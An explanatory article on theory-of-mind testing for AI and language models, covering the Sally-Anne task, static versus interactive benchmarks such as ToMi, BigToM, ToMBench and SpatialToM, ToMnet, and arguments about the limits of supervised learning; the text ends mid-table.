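# Static and interactive tests of theory of mind in AI, and the limits of supervised tasks for inferring mental states

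## What a theory-of-mind test is, and where it places the one tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others, and to use them to predict or respond to what others do. People rely on it when they keep quiet about a surprise party or explain a joke to someone who came in late. Psychologists have tested apes and children for it since the late 1970s. In recent years computer scientists have given similar tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They disagree about what a pass shows, and much of the disagreement is about whether the test only has the model read about other people or requires it to interact with them.

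The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to get at bananas. The trainer held each tape on its last five seconds, offered her two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to remove heavy blocks from a box.

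Fifty years earlier, Wolfgang Köhler had put food out of his apes' reach and watched what they did. Premack and Woodruff deliberately departed from this approach because they wanted to test whether Sarah understood someone else's problem. They had her watch an actor and choose from prepared answers. This raised a difficulty that the field still faces. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it, or picked what she would have done herself in the actor's place. Premack and Woodruff discussed both explanations and acknowledged that the experiment could not distinguish them from their own.

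### The Sally-Anne story

A false-belief task asks what someone will think or do when their belief no longer matches the facts. The belief has to be false because, if it were true, the person being tested could predict the behavior from the facts alone. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic version in 1983, and PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reproduces their abstract. In each of two stories, children watched a character put an object in one place and leave, saw the object move to another place in his absence, and were asked where he would look for it on his return. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds.

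Two years later, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted this puppet play to test whether autistic children lack the ability, comparing them with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Their simpler version became the standard one, according to Bloom and German (2000). As Leslie (2000) describes it, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble from the basket to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

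It helps to write the parts down separately:

- The fact: the marble is in the box.
- Sally's belief: the marble is in the basket, because that is where she left it and she saw nothing afterwards.
- The predicted action: Sally looks in the basket.

Leslie points out that predicting Sally's action from her belief also requires assuming that she wants the marble. If she had come back for her coat, her belief about the marble would predict very little. Anyone who predicts her action directly from where the marble actually is, without considering her belief, answers "the box".

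Testers usually add two control questions, asking where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) lists them alongside the belief question. Testers ask them because following the story takes abilities that have little to do with understanding minds. Bloom and German note that the child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations, and a failure at any of these may lead to a wrong answer.

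Wimmer and Perner also varied the character's goal while keeping his belief the same. He might want to help a friend find the object or to mislead a rival. Since he still believes the object is in the old location, he will send the friend there and the rival to the other place, where the object actually is. Children who had correctly predicted his search got this right 85% of the time. A tester who asks only about the character's belief doesn't find out whether the child can work out how his advice depends on both his belief and his goal.

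Stories can also nest one mind inside another, and the number of nested minds is the order of theory of mind. "She thinks that p" is first order, and "he thinks that she thinks that p" is second order. In the usual second-order example, an ice cream man tells Mary and John that he will keep his van in the park all afternoon. After Mary goes home, the man tells John that he is moving to the church, and on his way there he runs into Mary and tells her too. The first-order question is whether Mary knows that the van is at the church, and she does. The second-order question is where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. He thinks she will go to the park, because he doesn't know that she met the man.

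### Two formats

When AI researchers took over these tasks, they mostly kept the story and the question. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, write the resulting format out formally. The tester has a story S, a question Q and a set of options c₁, c₂, …, cₖ, exactly one of them correct. The model picks the option that it considers most probable given S and Q. Over N such items,

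accuracy = (items on which the model picks the correct option) / N.

The Sally-Anne story has two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about half of the items right. This kind of test is a static benchmark because its inputs and reference answers are fixed, and the model's answers don't change what it is shown next.

In an interactive benchmark, the model's actions or words change what its partners do and what it sees next. "Partner" covers any other agent with whom the model interacts, human or artificial, and includes an opponent. By step t the model has a history of observations x and of its own actions a:

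hₜ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ).

Its policy π is the rule that turns this history into the next action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The partner q then responds, and the model receives a reward rₜ. Over n steps the score is

V(π, q) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

In these formulas, the history includes the model's own actions, so a clumsy early move can leave the model with a different and harder problem later. The score also depends on the partner. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the policy "always paper" earns 10 points in ten rounds against someone who always plays rock, and loses 10 against someone who always plays scissors. An answer key therefore couldn't list "paper" as correct without specifying the opponent.

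Gong and colleagues describe conversation with a person in much the same way. The history is the dialogue so far, and the action is the next utterance. Instead of a single reward, they use scores that vary with the situation, such as whether the user's task got done or how satisfied the user was. In their formula, the model also infers the person's mental state before it replies, but we can't tell from a score for the finished task alone whether it did so.

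### Four distinctions behind one word

Researchers commonly sort theory-of-mind tests into two groups. *CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark built on stories and pictures, follows an earlier survey in calling them "story-based" and "interactive". These labels combine four distinctions, and a test can be on the story-based side of one and the interactive side of another.

Whether a test is static or interactive depends on the flow of events, as described above. Whether the model is an observer or a participant depends on its stake in those events. An observer judges a scene from outside, while a participant acts in the scene and is affected by the outcome. Static tests usually make the model an observer and interactive tests usually make it a participant, but there are exceptions. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors against a machine that always throws rock is a participant because each throw affects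 whether they win, but the game is static because no throw changes what the machine does next.

Tests also differ in whether the tester asks about a mental state or leaves the model to notice that one matters. The question "Where does Sally think the marble is?" reveals that Sally's belief is relevant. A household robot that sees Sally heading for the basket gets no such hint. *MindHelper* (2026), a benchmark for assistive agents, treats noticing when mental states matter as a separate ability. The agent has to determine when it needs to reason about them, and then whether to step in or stay silent.

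Finally, the tester can compare an answer with a label or measure the outcome of an action. Measuring an outcome doesn't require anyone to have settled the right answer beforehand, as a label does, only that someone can tell whether things went well.

Published descriptions often fail to distinguish interaction among the people in a test from interaction by the model being tested. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), for instance, places FANToM, a set of questions about finished conversations, in a line of work that moved from static stories to interactive environments. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same benchmark as one that leaves the model an observer answering questions. The second description is the relevant one for a claim about the model, because only the people in the transcripts interact.

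Four examples show how the distinctions combine.

| Test | Flow | Place of the model | Prompting | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a conversation transcript | Static | Observer | Asked about a mind | Labelled answer |
| Choice of action after a fixed story | Static | Observer | Left to notice | Labelled answer |
| Forecaster watching a live game | Static | Observer | Asked about the players | Known probabilities |
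| Player in that game | Interactive, if the opponent reacts | Participant | Left to notice | Outcome of action |

FANToM belongs in the top row. T4D fits the next row; *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists it as a multiple-choice test. A Sally-Anne version of such an item might offer a choice of people to tell about the box, including Sally, and never mention belief. This comes closer to using a belief than the plain question does, but the choice does not make Sally walk over to the box or leave anyone better or worse off.

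The forecaster is the least obvious case. In *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025), language models watch two simulated players play rock-paper-scissors. The players draw on 19 strategies. Some always make the same throw, others mix throws in fixed proportions, and three are reactive rules, such as "win last" and "copy last". The model receives a description of the strategies and the rounds played so far. It then judges which strategies are in play and forecasts how often the first player will win, draw and lose. A program computes the true frequencies and measures the forecast's error.

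Suppose that "always paper" meets "always rock". The true probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss are 1, 0 and 0. A hesitant model answers 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its Brier score, the sum of the squared errors, is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, where a perfect forecast would get 0. Wang and Liu also compute cross-entropy, which punishes a forecast for giving a low probability to what actually happens, and the squared error in the expected payoff, here (1 − 0.25)² or about 0.56. They rescale and average the three into one figure. (They leave the Brier score as it is on the ground that it cannot exceed 1, although with three outcomes their formula can reach 2.)

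Wang and Liu have a good reason for keeping the model out of the game. A win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, insight into the opponent and luck in one number, and a player may win without having understood much. Forecasts isolate the understanding, but the model never has to act on it. Wang and Liu call their framework interactive, but the interaction is between a human user and a web page, where the user can change the strategies and watch the errors rise and fall. The model's forecasts don't affect the next throw, so the test is static even though the game is live.

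If the same model played the game itself, it would be in the bottom row, and the tester would be measuring something different. The forecaster needs only what the literature calls literal theory of mind, which means predicting or reporting what another agent thinks or will do. Functional theory of mind means adapting one's own actions well to the particular partner one has.

A single test, EnactToM, can measure both whether AI agents act on what others know and whether they can report it when asked. Several agents share a simulated household, each with private information and a limited number of messages. In one kind of task, one agent puts a bowl on a table and another must confirm that it is there. The second agent can do this only if it has seen the bowl or heard about it, so the first has to realise, unprompted, that its partner needs telling. Juneja and colleagues count the task as solved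 if the household ends up in the required state. After the episode, they separately ask each agent what another agent knows, such as what state that other agent thinks the fridge is in.

### How many tests let the model act

The standard complaint that AI research treats the model as a spectator goes back to *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023). They reviewed 21 benchmarks and found only three that treated the model as an active agent, one that perceives its surroundings, communicates with others and acts to complete a task.

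Even three is a generous count, because the review's own table classes two of them as inference tasks. One of these is MindCraft, in which two partners with different knowledge and skills build structures together in the video game Minecraft. Its dataset includes questions about what a player knows and is working on. Only SymmToM, a grid world whose agents can all see, hear, speak and move, is classed as reinforcement learning, which means training with rewards for the results of actions.

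Ma and colleagues called for "situated" tests that place the model in a physical environment and among other agents. Their own pilot study only partly did this. They simulated scenes in a grid world, such as one agent moving a ball while another is shut in a side room, then described the moves in text and asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT multiple-choice questions, with 100 instances for each of ten tasks. The scenes were new, which reduces the risk of memorised answers, but the models still read about other agents and answered questions about them.

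That was the position in 2023. Two years later, Sarıtaş and colleagues added about twenty entries to the same table, a few of them games between agents. In one, three agents search an unexplored area for bombs and must defuse them together. Testing practice had changed less overall. Of the 49 papers in their review that ran experiments on language models, 39 reported automatic measures such as accuracy against known answers, and only five used anything besides text.

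The number of tests that count as interactive also depends on the rule used. Sarıtaş and colleagues class a model as a social interactor if it engages with people or other agents by generating actions. They therefore include COKE, in which a model reads about a social situation and writes likely actions and feelings, although they do not mark it as mutual interaction in their table. Fewer tests would count under a stricter rule that required someone to react to the model's output.

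Researchers have since built tests specifically for interaction. EnactToM has 300 tasks, and a program writes harder ones as models improve. *MindHelper* also names SoMi-ToM, which likewise puts the model among other agents in a simulated world. Such tests are still a minority. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, repeats a 2024 argument that the great majority of benchmarks test only literal theory of mind. *MindHelper*, from June, gives a more recent and slightly milder estimate, that most existing benchmarks consist of either questions about mental states, which the model answers offline, or team tasks that measure coordination.

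## Why most tests use fixed stories, and the case for them

Most theory of mind tests for language models consist of a finished story and a question because psychologists had tested children that way and language researchers already tested their own programs that way. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* covers more than ten recent benchmarks and traces the majority to established psychological tests. The usual sources are the Sally-Anne story and the Smarties task, in which a child learns that a sweet tube holds something other than sweets and then says what a newcomer will expect to find in it. The format was also attractive because a program that generates a story can work out the answer along with it, and because people can take the same test as the machine.

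### Generated stories

In 2016, researchers at Facebook released bAbI, twenty toy tasks for programs that answer questions about short texts. In one, Mary goes to the bathroom, John moves to the hallway, Mary travels to the office, and the program has to say where Mary is. Within a few years the best programs failed only one or two of the twenty. None of the tasks involved anyone's beliefs, so in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues generated Sally-Anne stories in the same style. Later researchers call their dataset ToM-bAbI.

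In the basic story, Anne and Sally are in the kitchen and the milk is in the fridge. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. In a second version, Sally stays and watches. In a third, Sally leaves but comes back after Anne has gone. Every container is transparent, so Sally sees where the milk is now, but Anne doesn't know that Sally has seen it. Each version has four questions.

| Question | Sally stays | Sally leaves | Sally leaves and returns after Anne has gone |
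|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

In the middle column, a program that always names the milk's first location answers both belief questions correctly but fails the question about where the milk really is.

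Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published ToMi, the successor to this dataset, in 2019. They kept the plot but balanced the types of story and added characters and sentences that don't affect the answer. They also asked every type of question about every story. For the milk story, the questions are where the milk is and was, where Sally and Anne will each look for it, and where each thinks the other will look. Under their stricter measure, story accuracy, a model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly.

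A generated answer key can still be wrong. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that ToMi contained some mislabelled second-order questions, and that human readers' answers differed from the key when they relied on common sense about particular objects. Newer generators, such as the one in *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), track what each character knows as the story unfolds and derive the answers from that record.

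### What later benchmarks added

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the questions to fourth order and let the characters lie. In one story, five people enter a workshop where a pear is in a red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, followed by Charlotte and Benjamin. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella, now alone, moves it back to the chest and leaves. Outside, Aiden announces that the pear is in a blue drawer.

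Whether anyone believes Aiden depends on rules that accompany the story. A listener believes a speaker who left the room after the listener did, and a speaker assumes that everyone believes what he says. Charlotte left before Aiden, so she believes him and thinks the pear is in the drawer. Isabella left after Aiden and knows it is in the chest. But Aiden assumes she believes him, so the correct answer to where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is would be the drawer. The answer is certain only because He and colleagues set rules of trust that real people don't always follow.

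Each question has 15 options, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), so a model that guesses gets about 6.7% right. GPT-4 scored just under 60% in June 2023. He et al. also computed a joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if the model also got all the lower-order questions about the same story right. Joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect on questions about reality to nearly zero on fourth-order questions.

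The next step was to vary the causes of a belief one at a time. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a test built from a causal template with slots for what a character wants, sees, believes and does. GPT-4 filled each slot with a sentence. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk if she sees the swap, and oat milk if she doesn't. The two versions differ by only one sentence. In a control version, a musician starts to play and no one swaps the milk. The 200 filled templates, with 25 conditions each, produced 5,000 test items.

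These benchmarks mostly test beliefs, usually about where something is. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses eight kinds of test from psychology and covers 31 abilities, including understanding hints, white lies, sarcasm and mixed emotions. In one item, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The model first picks the emotion that Mike is likely to show. It is then told that he feels guilty rather than proud, and has to pick the reason. The options include that he made a serious mistake and fears discovery, and that his brother works without a day off to pay for his lessons. Chen and colleagues wrote all 2,860 questions from scratch, because language models had probably seen the published psychological tests in training. After two rounds of checking and discussion, they agreed on 99.4% of the answers.

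Each ToMBench question covers mental states within a single short scene. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynToM, in which mental states change over five linked scenes. In one story, Angela worries about Kevin, who is unhappy in his construction job. When they next meet, he has begun to dread going to work, and she has looked up training courses for him. The model has to say whether Angela's emotion has changed between the scenes and, if so, whether it went from concern to sadness or to growing concern and worry.

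Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the sequence of mental states first and the dialogue second, so the answer key was set before the dialogue was written. Ten graduate students who answered part of the test agreed with the key on 77.7% of the questions, and GPT-4o agreed on 64.0%. On questions about a single moment, GPT-4o scored higher than the students for emotions, intentions and actions. On questions about change, it scored between 44.5% and 55.6%, while the students scored between 73.8% and 78.7%. The students' score also leaves some doubt about the key. They may have been careless with the other 22% of the questions, or an answer in the key, such as "growing concern and worry", may not be the only reasonable reading of a conversation.

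### How far the format stretches

Two benchmarks from 2026 keep the fixed format but require much more than one answer about one belief. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) has the model write out what every character in a story believes. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box and still list, among Bob's beliefs, that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should believe that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box. A question about where Bob will look would not reveal this mistake.

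The test has two stages. In the first, the model reads one of 895 ToMBench stories and lists the facts and each character's beliefs. Another model, GPT-5, matches this list against a reference list. Precision P is the share of the model's entries that match something in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference that the model recovered, and the score is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

If half of a model's entries match and it recovers three quarters of the reference, its score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. In the second stage, the model receives the reference beliefs and labels each one in seven ways: how deeply it nests one mind in another, whether it is true, who has access to the information, whether the story states or implies it, what it is about, how the character acquired it, and whether something like deception is involved.

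The best model in the first stage, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6%. Models recovered plain facts more reliably than beliefs, and in the second stage they were often wrong about who had access to what. The rankings differed from those on ToMBench's own questions about the same stories. For example, Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, came second at listing beliefs but last of nine at answering questions.

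The greater detail makes the answer key less certain. People wrote the reference lists for only 21 stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rest. Bawatneh and colleagues chose it because its lists came closest to the human ones, but its F₁ against them was only 72.9%. When they replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge, every score they compared rose by 14 to 19 points, though the order of the models hardly changed. We can therefore trust the ranking more than the scores themselves.

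*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the format differently, by showing the model images or video from a camera that one agent wears as it moves around a simulated home with a second agent. Its 1,172 questions fall into 14 types on three levels: what the second agent can see, what it knows or believes, and what would be a good action given that knowledge.

One type of question involves six closed cabinets, one of which contains a towel. The camera wearer checks three cabinets alone, then watches the second agent check two. The question is which cabinets the second agent believes the camera wearer knows don't contain the towel. By the stated rule, a cabinet counts only if the second agent could see the camera wearer while opening or closing it. In the published example, the second agent faces the camera at cabinet 5 but has its back to the camera at cabinet 1, so the answer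 is cabinet 5 alone. The camera wearer also knows about cabinet 1 and the three it checked earlier, but the second agent has no evidence of this.

Another type tests coordination with a multiple-choice question. There are four identical bottles in the home, and the second agent has seen two of them, B and D. Both agents will choose a bottle at the same moment without talking. The second agent takes the nearest bottle it has seen, which is B, at 2.64 metres against 3.96 for D. Of the two bottles the second agent has not seen, the camera wearer must take the one farther from B, which is A, at 3.38 metres against 2.02 for C. The model has to predict a partner's choice from what the partner has seen and then choose accordingly. However, neither agent carries out the choice, and the correct answer follows from the distances and the stated rule.

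Yin and colleagues compute the answers from the simulator's record of positions, lines of sight and actions, so the answer key doesn't depend on a language model's reading of a story. They also ran what amounts to a full-information condition, which reveals the hidden facts so that any remaining failures must have another cause. On 280 questions, they replaced the videos with a written record of where everything was and what each agent did, and GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. Much of the apparent failure to reason about minds therefore came from trouble with seeing or with the video format, which this test can't separate because the record changed both at once. But on questions about how a belief changes when someone moves an object, accuracy rose only from 25% to 45%. In 14 of these questions, the second agent couldn't have known which object had moved, and the model recognised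 this in only five.

### What fixed tests do well

Fixed stories are useful mainly because researchers can control what changes between them. Gandhi and colleagues argue that earlier tests without control conditions made it hard to tell where a model went wrong. In the ToM-bAbI study by Nematzadeh and colleagues, one neural network usually answered the second-order question correctly but often failed the first-order one, which people find easier. The researchers noticed that the first-order answer differs between the two stories in which Sally leaves, while the second-order answer is "fridge" in both. When they made the first-order answers the same too, even though one was then wrong, the network learned everything almost perfectly. Its earlier errors had come from difficulty distinguishing the two similar stories. This cause would have been much harder to isolate in a live exchange, where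 each reply leads to a different next step.

Fixed tests are also easy to repeat because the stories don't change. To compare this year's model with next year's on an interactive test, a researcher needs the same partner for both. If that partner is a commercial language model, its maker may have withdrawn it by then. Even on a fixed test, a model's answer can depend on the order of the options. Chen and colleagues shuffled the options five times for most models and took the most frequent choice.

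Test designers chose multiple choice mainly to save money and avoid disagreements among human markers. A program can mark all the answers to DynToM's 78,100 questions. The savings are smaller for more ambitious formats. OmniToM took more than a thousand hours of human work to develop and needs a second language model to mark its first stage.

Finally, a fixed test can separate the inference of a belief from the planning of an action. Wang and Liu had this in mind when they kept their forecaster out of the game of rock-paper-scissors. BigToM does it by asking about Noor's belief in one condition and about her next action in another. To predict the action, a model has to consider each belief b that she might hold:

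P(action | what she saw, what she wants) = Σ_b P(action | b, what she wants) × P(b | what she saw).

Suppose Noor missed the swap, and a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to her believing that the pitcher holds oat milk and 0.1 to her believing that it holds almond milk. It assigns a probability of 0.95 to her serving the drink if she believes it's oat milk, and 0.1 if she believes it's almond milk. The predicted probability that she serves it is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. A bad prediction could come from the model's estimate of what she believes or its estimate of how she would act on that belief, and the belief question tests only the estimate of what she believes.

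### People and models on the same test

People can take these tests too, so researchers can compare the models' scores with theirs. Two comparisons from 2024 became the best-known evidence that language models had reached human levels.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave eleven models 40 newly written false-belief tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes two kinds of task. In one, a character sees a closed container with a misleading label, and in the other, something changes while a character is away. A model could pass by assuming that characters are always mistaken, so Kosinski added three matching stories to each task in which the character's belief is true, then wrote a reversed version of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. Older models solved none, GPT-3.5 solved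 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, when someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 had made the right inference but avoided committing to it. The faux pas test was the only one on which Llama 2 beat people, apparently because it tended to assume that speakers didn't know their remarks were hurtful.

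ToMBench gave a less favourable result in the same year. Twenty graduate students scored 85.4% across its eight tasks, while the best version of GPT-4 scored 75.3%, although it did better than the students on false beliefs. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4's advantage on false beliefs to the many published false-belief stories that a model could have learned from, and to the rigid template that their own stories follow.

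Newer models do better on ToMBench's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, averaged 80.7% on the stories that OmniToM reuses. That score isn't directly comparable with the students' 85.4%, because Bawatneh and colleagues left out one of the eight tasks and averaged by story.

SpatialToM compares 2026 models with people on a much harder fixed test. Averaged over the 14 question types, Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.0%, GPT-6 Astra 61.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 47.2%. Gemini reached 71.7% when it kept written notes as it watched. On a sample of 70 questions, people scored 93.6% and Gemini with notes scored 75.7%. However, the people tested were Yin and colleagues themselves, who knew the test well. The models also did much better with a written record, so the gap is a weaker guide to how they would do on Kosinski's short written stories than it might seem.

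### When the AI only advises

A fixed test might be enough for one kind of use. If a person asks an AI what a colleague probably believes, and then decides alone what to do, the AI only has to report the belief correctly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), who call current theory-of-mind benchmarks broken in *Position*, agree that literal theory of mind would be enough in important cases. They add that this kind of help is most useful when the AI knows more about the situation than the person does.

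They reply, first, that people often decide how much an AI may do on its own by how reliable they expect its decisions to be, and that its reports about beliefs are poor evidence of this. Second, even when the AI can't act, the person would usually find it useful for the AI to recommend an action. Someone who asks what a colleague believes about a missed deadline usually also wants to know whether to raise it. To answer that, the AI has to judge how the colleague would react.

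The second reply is a weaker objection to fixed tests than to belief questions. A tester can include a recommendation in the answer key, as SpatialToM does with the bottles, if a stated rule determines which choice is best. The colleague example has no such rule, because whether it was wise to bring up the deadline depends on how this particular colleague responds, and a fixed story can only include a response that its writer has already chosen.

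## The case against treating mental-state inference as supervised learning

The correct answers used to score a model on a test can also be used to train it. In supervised learning, a program receives inputs paired with correct answers, called labels, and adjusts itself until it gives the correct answers for new inputs. There are four main arguments against teaching theory of mind this way. First, the program may learn a simpler rule than the intended one. Second, nobody can observe a real mind directly to get the labels. Third, different mental states can produce the same behaviour. Fourth, when someone has to act on a prediction, some errors do far more harm than others. Only the second argument is specific to supervised learning, and even that problem has a partial workaround.

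### ToMnet

The usual example is ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). ToMnet is a neural network, a program with many numbers that are adjusted during training, and it learns to predict simulated agents from their observed behavior. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the setting as an 11-by-11 grid with randomly placed walls and four different objects. An agent receives a reward for reaching an object and a small penalty for each step it takes and each wall it hits.

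ToMnet has three parts:

- The character network reads an agent's moves in earlier episodes and condenses them into a short list of numbers. An agent that always went for the blue object gets a different list from one that went for the green.
- The mental-state network does the same with the agent's moves so far in the current episode.
- The prediction network combines both lists with the present layout of the grid. It gives a probability for each possible next move and for each object that the agent might end up taking.

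Training compares these probabilities with what the agent then did. If the network gave "up" a probability of 0.7 and the agent went up, the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the agent went left, which the network had given a probability of only 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce the average penalty. The labels are actions, so nobody has to label what an agent wants.

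Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent that prefers the blue object must first visit another square, and while it is there, the blue object trades places with another one. The agent sees only the part of the grid around it, so if the swap happens out of sight, it still heads for the old location. ToMnet learned to predict this, and its predictions changed much more after swaps the agent could see than after swaps it could not. In another experiment, the agents also reported where they took each object to be, and ToMnet learned to predict the reports.

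The network needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, according to a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that Mao and colleagues cite. To reach that level by six months, an infant who learned this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The comparison is a little unfair because the network starts from almost nothing, whereas newborns already prefer to look at faces.

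Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, name three limits of ToMnet's design, which Rabinowitz and colleagues had acknowledged themselves. ToMnet learned from labels, it saw the whole grid and every agent in it, and it never acted. These limits are independent. For example, a supervised program could be given only a partial view of the grid, and a program that acts could also learn from labels.

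### Shortcuts

Training changes a network only in ways that improve its score on the training examples. If several rules earn the same score, the network may learn any of them, including one that has nothing to do with minds. Small simulated worlds usually allow several such rules, so a high score is weak evidence that the network infers beliefs.

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, apply this argument to the false-belief test in the grid. The researchers hoped that the network would track what the agent believed. Aru and colleagues point out that it could instead have used some combination of positions and distances. To see how, suppose that every agent sees two squares in each direction and that there are no walls nearby. Here are two rules for predicting where it will go:

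- If the agent saw the swap, it will go to the new location, and otherwise to the old one.
- If the swap happened within two squares of the agent, it will go to the new location, and otherwise to the old one.

The distance rule and the rule about seeing give the same prediction in every such case, so no amount of training on these cases favours the rule about seeing. Their predictions differ, and the distance rule is wrong, if a wall hides a swap one square away or if an agent with longer sight watches a swap three squares away.

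Premack and Woodruff had the same difficulty with the chimpanzee Sarah, who might have been completing a familiar sequence. Aru and colleagues note that researchers have argued for decades about whether chimpanzees and infants pass such tests by understanding minds or by following simpler cues. They also distinguish measuring an ability from teaching it. Children learn theory of mind outside the Sally-Anne test, which only samples what they have learned. A network trained on the test itself has had no other experience from which to learn it.

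One reply is that Aru and colleagues list rules the networks might have used but, as they acknowledge, do not show that the networks used them. They add that adults also rely on quick rules about other people, especially when distracted, so using a rule does not by itself distinguish a machine from a person.

A better reply is that researchers can test the network on cases that separate the rules, such as the hidden swap. They can also look inside the network, which Aru and colleagues think should be the main contribution of this research. A linear probe is a simple program that tries to read a given fact, such as where the agent thinks the blue object is, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network might not be using it. To check, researchers can disable the part that carries the information. If the network still predicts just as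 well, it didn't need that part.

None of this is peculiar to supervised learning, since Aru and colleagues list agents trained by reward among their examples too.

### Labels

A supervised program needs a correct answer for each training example. Beliefs and feelings are not visible, so someone has to supply those answers. In a simulation or a written story, they come from whoever made the rules. In real life, they usually come from an annotator who watches the person or reads what they wrote, then judges what they believe or feel. The program learns to reproduce these rules or judgements, including any systematic errors in them.

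Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, considers it hard or even impossible to train a machine on labels of people's true mental states, because in realistic situations the information is unavailable and there may not even be a definite fact to record. He argues that people don't learn from such labels either, because they seldom tell each other directly what they are thinking.

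The gap between an annotator's judgement and the person's own is clearest for emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the labels writers gave their own texts with those given by other people and language models, and found substantial differences. Human annotators did better when demographically similar to the writer, but telling a language model about the writer's background helped only slightly. These results suggest that adding more annotators of the same kind won't fix the problem, because they all lack the same context. However, emotions in short texts may be harder to judge than a belief about where someone left her keys, and writers can be wrong about their own feelings.

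A defender of supervised learning can answer that the label need not be a mental state. ToMnet mostly learned from actions, which anyone can record. Cuzzolin accepts this form of supervised learning, in which the program predicts what someone will do, sees what they do and corrects itself. *MindZero* (2026) also aims to teach mental reasoning without annotations. In a story like Sally's, the label is hardly in doubt, because the storyteller establishes that she missed the move. The objection is strongest for situations least like such a story, such as DynToM's conversations, where students often disagreed with the answer key.

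When actions are the labels, the program no longer depends on annotators' opinions about mental states, but it has to infer those states from the actions, without labels for them.

### Two explanations for one walk

A woman walks past café A and goes into café B. Perhaps she prefers B. Or perhaps she prefers A and thinks that it is closed. Suppose that we consider the two explanations equally likely to begin with, and that each gives this walk a probability of 0.9. After n such walks,

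odds = (1 / 1) × (0.9 / 0.9)ⁿ = 1.

The odds are still even after a thousand walks. A program trained to predict her walks would be no better at distinguishing the explanations, because its average penalty is the same whichever one its predictions reflect.

Now someone tells her that A is open, and she believes it. The explanations no longer agree.

| What she does | If she prefers B | If she prefers A and thought it was closed |
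|---|---|---|
| Passes A and goes to B, before she hears | 0.9 | 0.9 |
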